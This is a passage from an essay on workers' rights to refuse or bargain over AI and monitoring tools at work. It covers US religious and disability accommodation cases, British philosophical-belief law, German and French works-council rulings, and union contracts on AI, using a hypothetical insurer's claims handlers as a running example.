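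Unravelling would be less complete in a real office. Some attentive handlers would refuse because they value their privacy, so the manager could not be sure what a refusal meant. The scores may also measure attention poorly, but unravelling requires only that the manager believe them. The example still shows why an opt-in has to do more than forbid punishment. It works only if managers can see neither the scores nor who refused, and an employer that accepts both conditions has few business reasons to offer the device.

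This is the best answer to the charge that AB 1883 is paternalistic. Paternalism means restricting someone's choices for her own good. The handler who would score 10 probably doesn't need protection from headbands. The law takes away one way for her to impress her manager, but mainly for the sake of the other nine, on the same reasoning as a minimum wage. She can still buy her own brain-sensing headphones, and loses only the option of giving her employer the signal.

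The charge is stronger when nobody else is affected. Suppose a handler finds that a headband's reminders to take breaks prevent her headaches, and the insurer is willing to pay for one and never see the data. It is unclear from the text whether an employer "uses" a tool that it only buys. If it does, the law forbids the insurer from buying her the headband, though this would harm nobody. The loss is small, since the insurer can give her the money instead, but a ban on employers *seeing* neural data would have avoided it.

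Some supporters of a ban, including unions that backed AB 1883, have argued that neural data could let employers work out opinions that workers have not chosen to share. Current headbands can't do that, but they can give a false score for fatigue or attention, which could lead an employer to deny a worker a promotion. A ban protects workers from inaccurate devices now and from more accurate ones later. A rule that relied on informed consent would protect them less well, because workers can't test the devices or know what later software will do.

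Safety devices raise a different issue, because banning them can hurt people outside the firm. Business groups wanted an exception for tools in vehicles that detect unsafe driving. Oakland Privacy replied that other methods could work just as well as biometric surveillance. If that is true of detecting fatigue, the narrow reading of the law does little harm, since cameras and vehicle data remain available. If EEG does catch lapses that cameras miss, as its makers say, the narrow reading could leave some sleeping drivers undetected, and the broad reading would protect other motorists better.

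Legislators could have dealt with this by naming the jobs in which an employer may use the device, as the polygraph act does. They could have let the employer see only a fatigue level, required it to delete the raw signal, and demanded independent evidence that the device worked better than a camera. These limits would have served drivers and other motorists better than either reading of the present clause, which leaves "safety" undefined. On the broad reading, an insurer could try to argue that its headbands keep tired claims handlers safe from burnout.

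## Refusing AI on grounds of religion, belief or disability

California's ban on collecting brain signals covers every employee, whether or not she objects to the collection. An accommodation leaves the employer's requirement in place but excuses one person from it, because of her reason for objecting or because a disability makes the requirement unfair to her. An American worker who gets an accommodation can refuse and keep her job, which individual consent rarely allows.

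### How a claim works under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 staff to accommodate religious practice unless this would cause the business "undue hardship". In *DeVore v. University of Kentucky Board of Trustees* (2023), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky set out what each side must prove. The employee must show that she sincerely holds a religious belief that conflicts with a job requirement, that she told her employer about the conflict, and that it dismissed or disciplined her for not meeting the requirement. The employer must then prove that it could not accommodate her without undue hardship.

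The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, interprets "religious" broadly. According to *Section 12* (2021) of its compliance manual, a belief can be religious even if it involves no god and only one person holds it. It should concern ultimate questions such as life, purpose and death. Personal preferences and political or economic philosophies don't qualify. As an example of a personal preference, the EEOC describes a woman who won't cover a tattoo of her favourite band's logo because she says the band is practically her religion.

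Whether an employee has a claim depends on their motive, so a Seventh-day Adventist who avoids meat because of scripture has a claim that a colleague who avoids it for environmental reasons may lack. Employers should normally presume that a religious objection is sincere. But *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use*, by Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, suggests that an employer may reasonably ask questions if an employee first complains about having to learn the tool and mentions religion only after hearing that it is compulsory.

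Laurie DeVore, the plaintiff in the Kentucky case, managed a university office and refused weekly COVID tests. She said she had a God-given right to choose what happened to her body. The judge held that this was not a religious belief, because it would excuse her from any requirement she disagreed with. A coal company employee succeeded with a narrower objection, that using a hand scanner to record attendance would leave him with the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. In 2015 a federal jury awarded him over half a million dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the company had already let employees with hand injuries use a keypad instead, so it would have struggled to argue that doing the same for him was a hardship.

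He objected to the scanner itself, whereas DeVore objected mainly to being coerced. A claims handler who objects to a copilot because her employer is forcing her to use it would be in DeVore's position, so Title VII does little for workers who complain that consent under threat is worthless.

For decades employers could meet the hardship test easily. Lower courts read a 1977 Supreme Court decision to mean that anything above a trivial cost was enough, and the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky and Ohio accepted the cost of overtime. The Supreme Court changed this in 2023 in *Groff v. DeJoy*, which involved a postal worker who would not work on Sundays. Roll Call's *Supreme Court broadens religious protections for workers* (2023) quotes the ruling as requiring an employer to show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Employers must also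 look for alternatives, such as voluntary shift swaps, before they refuse a request. A burden on colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and their dislike of someone's religion doesn't count.

### Erin Maus and David Durman

Erin Maus, a software engineer at a technology and entertainment company in North Carolina, asked her employer in April 2026 to excuse her from using AI. She is a Unitarian Universalist, a member of a pluralistic religion that stresses the inherent worth of every person, and she cited ethical and environmental concerns. Futurism reports that her employer agreed in mid-May, although the Unitarian Universalist Association had no firm position on AI. She now writes and reviews her code by hand.

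Her case partly inspired David Durman, the University of Kentucky administrator, who edits grant applications and works on compliance. He has been a Humanist for about 30 years, following a non-religious ethical system centred on human well-being. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work* that Durman thinks letting AI think a situation through for him undercuts his "ability to be a moral actor". He doesn't object to autocorrect. The American Humanist Association helped him write to the university in late August, and the university approved his request on 25 September.

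Durman's exemption covers only his own use of AI. Mollman (2026) explains in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that Durman may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it. The university can review the arrangement as the technology and his job change.

Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work* implied that the university had a mandate, but Durman had applied in case it introduced one. TechRadar's *Kentucky man wins first ever religious exemption against using AI at work* referred to a "civil rights ruling", but no court or agency had ruled, and the exemption was not the first because Maus had got hers four months earlier. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, points out that neither case sets a precedent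 because both employers agreed to the exemptions.

If the university had refused Durman's request in September, he would probably have lost in court, because it had not yet required anything that conflicted with his beliefs and nobody had disciplined him. The request was still useful, because an employer can easily excuse someone from a rule that doesn't exist, and Durman now has a written decision that the university would have to reverse before applying such a rule to him.

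Nugent, who is sympathetic, objects that Durman could look at what an AI produces and still judge it for himself. This is a fair point about Humanism, though Durman could answer with the evidence that people tend to accept wrong advice from software. The objection matters little legally, because courts ask whether a belief is sincere and religious and do not judge its merits. Nugent also imagines a second Humanist who thinks it immoral *not* to use a tool that helps people. An employer could accommodate both, but only by letting one use AI and the other avoid it in the same job.

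### When AI does the main part of the job

Suppose the claims handler works in the Ohio office, shares Durman's beliefs, and refuses the copilot after the insurer makes it the normal way to settle claims. She settles 10 files a day by hand, while her colleagues settle 40 with the copilot. If a handler costs the insurer $80,000 a year, replacing the missing three-quarters of her output would cost about $60,000.

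Whether that is "substantial" depends on the comparison. The accommodation would add about 0.2% to the $32 million a year the insurer spends on its 400 handlers, but 19% for a broker with four. Under *Groff*, courts must consider the employer's size, which favours the handler at the large insurer. But the insurer could reply that no business has to pay a full salary for a quarter of the work. DeVore's employer was a large university, but the judge gave weight to her office having only two full-time employees and held that hiring someone else to cover for her would be an undue hardship. Federal appeals courts are still working out how to apply *Groff*.

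The cost also depends on how fast the insurer wants its staff to work. If it set the pace at 14 files a day, so that handlers could check every letter properly, she would be only four files behind and the accommodation would cost about $23,000. An insurer that sets a pace too fast for proper checking makes employees who refuse AI look more expensive to accommodate.

Before refusing her request, the insurer would have to consider other arrangements. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* lists manual work, alternatives that don't use AI, giving some tasks to other people and narrowing the role. The insurer could give her the disputed claims, site visits and suspected frauds, where the copilot probably saves the least time. This would work for one or two handlers, though colleagues who enjoy those files might resent losing them.

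If AI agents settle the claims themselves and handlers only approve the results, she may have nothing left to do by hand. The insurer could then move her to a comparable job, which the EEOC treats as a common accommodation, but just inviting her to apply for one would not be enough. The judge in DeVore's case noted that an appeals court had rejected the idea that employees should sacrifice their jobs to observe their religion. If no comparable job existed, she would probably lose her case.

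Whittney Barth, who directs Emory University's centre for law and religion, told Bloomberg Government that an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI occasionally. Maus, an engineer, told reporters that she had finished her coding tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI, but that is one person's comparison, and coding tools have improved quickly since. Michael Steinberg, a lawyer at Seyfarth, expects some accommodations that are reasonable today to become unreasonable within a year. Exemptions are therefore least secure for workers whose jobs AI does well, who may also be the ones who most want them.

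### Philosophical belief in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical as well as religious belief. The test for a philosophical belief comes from the case of Tim Nicholson, who said the property company Grainger had chosen him for redundancy because he believed in man-made climate change. In 2009 an appeal tribunal held that this belief could qualify if he genuinely held it and it was more than an opinion based on the information then available. It also had to concern a weighty aspect of human life and be cogent, serious and worthy of respect in a democratic society.

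The objection "This copilot makes too many mistakes" would fail, because it would no longer hold if the copilot improved. The belief that people should make the decisions that affect other people has a better chance. Tribunals have accepted ethical veganism, but in 2019 one rejected vegetarianism, partly because vegetarians have so many different reasons for it. Objections to AI are also varied. Durman cited jobs, the environment and the theft of creative work as well as moral responsibility, so he might do better in Leeds to rely on moral responsibility.

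A British employer has no separate duty to accommodate belief. The handler would have to argue indirect discrimination: that the copilot rule puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage, and that the insurer can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This is hard for anyone whose belief is unusual. An employee of the fashion company Mulberry lost her job after refusing to sign an agreement about copyright in her work. She based her claim on a belief in a person's right to own what they create. In 2018 an appeal tribunal rejected it, partly because she couldn't show that anyone else shared the belief. In Ohio, a belief held by one person can be enough. The handler in Leeds is usually better off than the one in Ohio on dismissal and monitoring, but she may be worse off on accommodation of belief.

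### Tools that a disabled worker cannot use

In both the United States and Britain, disability gives a stronger claim than belief. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations unless they would cause "significant difficulty or expense". In Britain, employers must make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts a disabled person at a more than trivial disadvantage, and the person doesn't have to show that anyone else is affected.

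A blind handler's screen reader may be unable to read the copilot's recommendations. The insurer would have to get the supplier to fix this, find another tool or let her work without one. A handler who stammers could ask for a person to score her calls if the monitoring software mistranscribes them, and one who gets migraines from pressure on her forehead could refuse the headband. The American law doesn't oblige an employer to remove a job's essential functions, but the essential function here is settling claims, and the copilot is only a way of doing it. The insurer could dispute this if its handlers now do little except supervise the copilot.

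Some disabled workers need AI tools. A dyslexic handler might write much better letters with a copilot, and the same laws could require an employer that bans AI to let her use one.

She usually has to disclose her condition to get any of this, and an American employer can ask for medical evidence if the disability isn't obvious. A worker who would rather not tell a manager, like the autistic participant in the Amellio study, has to give up her medical privacy to get the exemption.

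### Objections that no category covers

Suppose three handlers in Ohio refuse to use the copilot. The first is a Humanist who believes that she must make her own moral decisions. The second has no such philosophy but thinks it is bad practice to sign for a figure she hasn't worked out. The third expects the insurer to use her corrections to train her replacement. Only the Humanist has a claim under Title VII, even though accommodating any of them would cost the insurer the same, because each would still settle 10 files a day.

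There is a case for treating Durman differently. *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the American Humanist Association compares her to a conscientious objector in wartime. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1970, when it let men with deep moral convictions refuse to fight even if they weren't religious, but not men whose objections rested only on "policy, pragmatism, or expediency". An employer can't compensate someone for doing what she believes is wrong, but the insurer could offer the third handler a share of what it gains from her corrections.

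This defence works better against the third handler than against the second, who also thinks she would be doing wrong, in her case to the claimant. If she described her view as part of a comprehensive ethical outlook, she would sound much like Durman, who had a lawyer to help write his letter and go with him to the meeting. The law is meant to distinguish kinds of belief, but in practice the outcome will depend partly on whether people know how to describe their beliefs.

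The protected categories also correspond poorly to what a refusal costs the employer. A handler who refuses the headband because her brain signals are private would cost the insurer almost nothing, since she would settle as many claims as before. But privacy is not a protected ground, so in Ohio she would have to rely on the rules about medical examinations. The Humanist's refusal of the copilot could cost $60,000 a year, and the insurer may have to bear that cost.

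### Arguments over a general right to refuse

One solution would be to drop the categories and apply the *Groff* test to everybody. Any worker could refuse an AI tool unless the employer showed that the refusal would substantially raise its costs. Managers would no longer have to judge anyone's sincerity, and workers would not have to disclose their religion or their health. Agreement would also be much better evidence of consent if workers could refuse without losing their jobs. Mehta argues more simply that there is nothing progressive about imposing AI on people who already get their work done without it.

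The judge in DeVore's case gave the usual answer, that a privilege this broad would be a limitless excuse for avoiding unwanted obligations. Few people think an employee should be able to refuse email, and supporters of a general right to refuse AI would need to explain why AI is different. Refusals would also make claimants wait longer for their money and leave colleagues with more files.

The number of people who might use a broader right to refuse is a bigger problem than any objection of principle. Suppose four in ten of the insurer's 400 handlers refused the copilot, about the share of MedTech's staff who still hadn't used its assistant after three months of the quota. At $60,000 each, they would cost the insurer $9.6 million, or 30% of what it spends on handlers. That would be a substantial cost on any reading of *Groff*, so the insurer could start refusing requests. It would then have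 to choose between the Humanist and people who merely dislike the software, and if it chose by date of application, she might lose an exemption she would have under present law. A narrow right is partly unfair, but it keeps the number of exemptions low enough for employers to afford.

A weaker right would avoid this. British employees can ask for flexible hours for any reason, and the employer must consider the request and may refuse only on business grounds listed in law, such as extra cost. A similar right for AI tools would give the second handler a hearing and a written answer, though an insurer with a backlog could usually refuse her request.

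The objection about cost is much weaker against a right to refuse monitoring that goes beyond the work itself. If 160 handlers declined the headband, or refused to let managers read their private messages, the insurer would lose some information but would still settle as many claims. A right limited to refusing such monitoring would leave the insurer free to choose its staff's tools, and handlers could use it whether or not they had a religion.

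## Collective agreement in place of individual consent

Even with a right to refuse, the claims handler has to refuse alone, in front of the manager who writes her review. If she is the only one of 400 handlers to turn down the headband, the insurer can dismiss her and lose a four-hundredth of its output, but if all 400 turn it down, it can't settle any claims until it reaches an agreement with them. A union or an elected committee may therefore be able to refuse when no single worker safely can.

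Collective agreement also helps with pressure from colleagues. Handlers who would all be better off if nobody raced to close files can't easily keep an informal pact. A contract that stops the insurer from promoting people by files closed removes the reason to break it. Collective agreement also partly answers Cohen's point that people who are each free to leave may be unfree together. California's SB 947 follows similar reasoning when it lets a union, but not an individual employee, waive the bill's protection.

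### How German co-determination works

German law gives workers' representatives more control over workplace software than American or British law does. Employees in any workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, which is separate from a union. Council members have special protection against dismissal, so they can refuse the employer with less risk than an ordinary employee. However, most small workplaces don't have a council, and well under half of private-sector employees work somewhere that does.

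Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council a right of co-determination, meaning it can approve or block technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, regardless of the employer's intent. A copilot can easily qualify. The law firm CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, whose automatic meeting minutes show who said what. The insurer's copilot is a clearer case because it logs every recommendation a handler overrides.

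To introduce its copilot in Cologne, the insurer would have to tell the works council during planning and pay for an outside expert if the council needed one to assess the tool. The two sides would then negotiate a works agreement, which could limit how long the insurer keeps the logs and who may open them. The agreement would bind the insurer and all the staff it covers.

If the employer and the council can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. The council can therefore delay the copilot and shape its terms, but it can't block the copilot permanently if the committee decides to allow it.

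The insurer takes a risk if it switches the copilot on before either step is complete. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers, a labour court can suspend a system already in use and may find that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on it. For that period, a handler in Cologne could refuse the copilot without giving a reason of her own. Covington adds that a council elected after a system is already running can still claim its rights over it.

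These rights are stronger over software than over jobs. A railway company planned to merge departments and introduce new software, with dismissals and transfers to follow. Its works council wanted one conciliation committee to handle both the restructuring and the AI systems, but the regional labour court in Cologne refused on 31 August 2026 (Albrecht, 2026, *LAG Köln*). The committee can impose a decision on monitoring software, but it can only mediate over whether a restructuring goes ahead. The court thought that combining the two would let either side use the binding decision to force the restructuring through or stop it. The council would therefore have its say on the software after the restructuring talks had succeeded or failed, when the company would already have settled much of what the staff feared.

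### ChatGPT in Hamburg and a pilot in Nanterre

A medical technology manufacturer in Hamburg let its staff use ChatGPT at work and published guidelines for its use. Use was voluntary, and employees needed private accounts at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). On 16 January 2024, the labour court rejected the group works council's request for an emergency order blocking the tool.

Schulke and Papke, who write for the law firm that obtained the ruling, explain the court's reasoning in *Germany* without exaggerating the ruling's reach. The court found no device for monitoring staff, because the employer had installed nothing and couldn't see into private accounts. Browser records might show who visited the site, but an existing agreement covered browsers. The council also claimed a right over rules of conduct, but the court held that the guidelines concerned only how people did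 their work.

The first finding wouldn't help the insurer, which supplies the copilot and can read its logs. Schulke and Papke expect a different result where the employer provides the accounts. The second finding could help the insurer considerably. If an instruction to use AI is only an instruction about how to work, the council has no separate right over the mandate, and its power comes from the tool's record-keeping. Covington advises employers to expect co-determination when they set clear rules for using AI, so the point is unsettled. A works council could still use its agreement on the logs to bargain about quotas, since an insurer that isn't allowed to count an individual's queries can't enforce a target of 200.

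The court in Nanterre, outside Paris, ruled on a different right, the right to be consulted. French employers must consult an elected committee, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing important new technology, but they don't have to follow its opinion. In January 2024 a company presented its committee with a plan for several AI applications, then began using some of them before the committee had given an opinion. The company argued that the tools were still experimental, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French legal journal. On 14 February 2025 the court suspended the tools until the consultation ended. Some had been in use for months, which the judge treated as a first stage of deployment, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle : le forçage de la consultation du CSE*. The court also penalised the company financially.

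The Hamburg and Nanterre rulings are compatible. The Hamburg council wanted to block ChatGPT, which the employer neither supplied nor monitored, while the Nanterre committee wanted to be consulted on tools the employer had already begun to deploy. The Hamburg council was still entitled to information and consultation, but it couldn't get an order blocking ChatGPT by claiming that the employer had failed to provide them.

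French courts have since disagreed about which AI tools require consultation. In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered two press companies to switch off generative AI until they had consulted staff representatives, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for not complying, according to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, by the journalists' union SNJ. In January 2026 the Nanterre court again sided with staff, over software for tracking skills. Twelve days later a Paris court held that Copilot 365, Microsoft's office assistant, was not important enough to require consultation, as CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports. All three were urgent rulings by lower courts. A tool that recommends settlements and counts towards a claims handler's review changes the job much more than one that helps with emails, though an insurer in Paris could argue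 that its copilot resembles Microsoft's.

### The American duty to bargain

Where American workers have a union, federal law requires their employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, held in 1997 that an employer had to bargain before installing hidden cameras. In 1989 it decided that employers had to bargain over drug tests for current employees but not for job applicants. By analogy, the insurer would have to bargain over headbands for the handler but could require them of applicants without bargaining. This distinction fits the view that the employee faces a threat and the applicant an offer, though it leaves the applicant with nobody to bargain for her.

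The duty has several limits:

- The employer has to bargain but doesn't have to agree. Once talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can usually impose its last offer.
- The union may already have given up the right to bargain, in a contract clause that reserves decisions about methods and equipment to management. The Board has changed its mind more than once about how explicit such a clause must be.
- An employer may have to bargain only over the effects of some business decisions, such as severance pay after it closes a department. An insurer that handed all its claims to AI agents might say that this was one of them.
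- Staff can strike over a copilot, but the employer may hire permanent replacements, so refusing together is safer than refusing alone without being safe.

The largest limit is that only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Companies without a union can't simply copy the German model, because federal law forbids employers to set up or dominate a body that negotiates with them on behalf of staff. In 1992 the Board applied that rule to committees an Indiana manufacturer had created to discuss matters such as absence and pay. The handlers in Ohio would have to win a majority for a union and then negotiate a first contract, which often takes more than a year. The insurer could introduce all three technologies in that time, though it would have to bargain over any change it made after the vote.

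Several proposals in 2026 aimed to close this gap. On 30 November the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* urged Congress to pass measures such as the PRO Act, which would make organising easier. The version the House of Representatives passed in 2021 would have fined employers for retaliating against organisers and sent deadlocked first contracts to arbitration. It would help the Ohio handlers start bargaining, though it contained nothing about AI. Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, writes in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* that Republicans have repeatedly blocked such bills and that President Trump has destroyed the Board's independence. On 2 December In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* called on the incoming Democratic Congress to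 try again. Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him.

Sectoral bargaining is more ambitious, with one agreement covering a whole industry. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes it for AI at work, along with boards that set standards for each industry. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that having many union members is sometimes not enough during technological change. This is plausible for the insurer. If its handlers win a pace of 14 files a day and the two rival firms demand 40, its costs per claim will be far higher than theirs, and it may cut the jobs that the contract was meant to improve. An agreement covering all three insurers would remove that pressure, but it would also fix terms for both small and large firms.

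### What contracts say about AI

UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and casino workers, chose to bargain over new technology in general rather than one product at a time. In 2018 it won contract language that lets it do so while a contract is still running. Under the terms described in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026), management must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does and negotiate before using it. The language covers tools that change jobs as well as tools that replace them, and provides for employer-paid training and severance pay. Employers resisted, and technology was the last issue settled in a strike at Marriott that lasted more than 100 days. By the end of 2019 about a quarter of the union's members had such rights, and about two-thirds have them now.

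Workers can use collective agreements to change how a tool is used. Hotel housekeepers used to plan their own route through the rooms, until an app began assigning rooms one at a time and sent them back and forth with heavy carts. Housekeepers in Las Vegas collected their own data and won back the right to plan their work. Elsewhere, delivery drivers turned a monitoring system that could have led to discipline into a programme of coaching and joint review. These examples come from the union's own report, and the union had every reason to choose successes. Still, they suggest that workers may want to change a tool more often than refuse it, and individual consent gives them no way to change it.

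Canadian unions have had mixed results. At the University of Toronto, over 6,100 staff nearly went on strike in the autumn of 2026, mainly over job security. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that their new contract includes a letter of intent on AI, which recognises a need to protect employees' data, use human judgement in employment decisions and offer training. The contract contains no outright protection from AI agents. The Canadian Union of Public Employees wants contracts to ban collecting biometric data and using emotion recognition, but such bans are not yet common.

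Ontario's hospital workers can't legally strike, so arbitrators settle their contracts when talks fail. OPSEU, a union of public employees, asked for a clause requiring notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The case covered 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), the arbitrators rejected the request on 17 August 2026 because they considered the contract's existing provision on technological change broad enough to cover AI. The union can cite that reasoning if a hospital later denies that the provision applies to an AI tool.

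Explicit rights to refuse are rare. The best known is in the contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won after their 2023 strike. A studio could not require a writer to use AI software, although a writer could choose to use it if the studio agreed. The actors' contract of the same year required a performer's separate consent before a studio made a digital replica of them. Some actors objected that a studio could simply hire someone else if they refused, so consent would still be a condition of getting the work, even under a union contract. Unlike the writers' clause, the actors' clause does not protect a performer who refuses.

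### When the majority agrees and one worker doesn't

Suppose the insurer offers £1,000 a year to every handler if the union accepts compulsory headbands, and 260 of the 400 vote in favour. The other 140 must now wear one or leave. They face the same choice as before the vote, except that they will receive £1,000 a year if they stay, and their colleagues helped to impose the requirement.

In the United States the 140 workers can't negotiate their own terms, because the union represents everyone in the group that elected it. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a union could also consent to drug testing on behalf of the public employees it represented, even when one of them, a transit authority's custodian, rejected the terms.

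Whether a majority vote should stand in for individual consent depends on what the vote is about. Four hundred handlers who share files probably need one system for settling them, and somebody has to choose it. A majority vote is a fairer way to choose than a manager's decision, and a handler who prefers her old method has no right to keep it. But if she has a right to keep her brain signals private, 260 colleagues who are happy to share theirs can't give it up for her, just as they couldn't vote to publish her medical records. A collective agreement can settle what the headband records and forbid managers to see the scores, but she still needs to be able to refuse afterwards. UNESCO's Recommendation calls for both collective and individual approval.

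German and EU law limit what a works council can agree to on employees' behalf. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation committee's decision that let an insurance company continuously record and analyse how much work its claims staff did, because the monitoring invaded their privacy too deeply. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a works agreement can't reduce the protection the GDPR gives employees. The employee in that case had sued after his employer transferred more of his data to a personnel system than the works agreement allowed. He didn't need the works council to act for him, and a German court later awarded him €200.

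### Leaders who accept AI and members who don't

Collective agreement is a better substitute for consent when representatives want what their members want. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that some American union leaders who embrace AI are meeting resistance from their members. Unions also disagree with each other. Construction unions' members gain jobs from new data centres, while National Nurses United, the university professors' association and the flight attendants' union have backed a bill to pause building them.

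Union leaders who expect AI to arrive anyway may get better terms by helping to introduce it than by fighting it and losing. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an AI training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A teacher who wanted no AI in her classroom could object that the companies selling the tools were paying for her union's advice about them. The union could correctly answer that teachers who understand the tools are better able to bargain over them, but the money still gives members a reason to check that advice carefully.

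Union members can vote their leaders out, and many American unions also let them vote on contracts, although federal law doesn't require it. These votes are an imperfect guide to what members want. In the actors' 2023 ballot, 78% of those voting approved the contract, but only 38% of members voted, so fewer than a third of all members voted for its terms on digital replicas. Some of those may have disliked the AI terms and voted yes for the pay rise, or because they couldn't afford to strike any longer. A vote on a whole contract, like a click on a notice that covers everything at once, doesn't show whether someone agrees to each term. A union could hold a separate vote on intrusive monitoring, as it might on a strike.

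### Whether bargaining slows adoption

Employers object that technology changes too fast for collective agreements. Canadian employers have resisted guarantees because they don't yet know what AI will do, according to Wexler. German employers want to limit and speed up the involvement of works councils in some cases, as dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September. The German government presented 34 economic reforms on 2 July, and Covington expects changes that make it easier to introduce AI while respecting co-determination. German unions and employers have since agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

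Delay would harm claimants, among others. If the copilot let 400 handlers settle 14 files a day each instead of 10, the office would settle 1,600 more claims a day. A delay of two months, or about 40 working days, would mean that 64,000 claims were settled later than they could have been. A tool may also be out of date before the parties finish discussing it, and if every update needed a new agreement, the negotiations would never end.

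The length of the delay depends on how the employer handles consultation. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* puts the wait in France at one month, or two when the committee brings in an expert. The company in Nanterre had presented its plans 13 months before the court suspended them, so a complete consultation at the start would probably have taken less time than the dispute did. German employers can face a longer wait, because a council that must agree has more power to delay a decision than one that only gives an opinion. Some councils may use that power to win concessions on other issues.

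A little evidence suggests that co-determination doesn't hold firms back. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* reports that co-determined companies are more successful at digitalisation. But the foundation belongs to the German union federation, and co-determined companies tend to be large and might do better anyway. MedTech's quota is a more telling example. A staff committee could have told headquarters before the first warning letter that 200 queries a month took too much time. Instead, headquarters found out from its branches' complaints.

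An agreement can also cover a class of tools instead of a single product. The insurer and its staff could agree once on what any copilot may log and how fast staff must work with it, and renegotiate only if a new version did something they had ruled out. The notice period could run while the insurer connects the copilot to its files and trains its handlers, which would take several months anyway.
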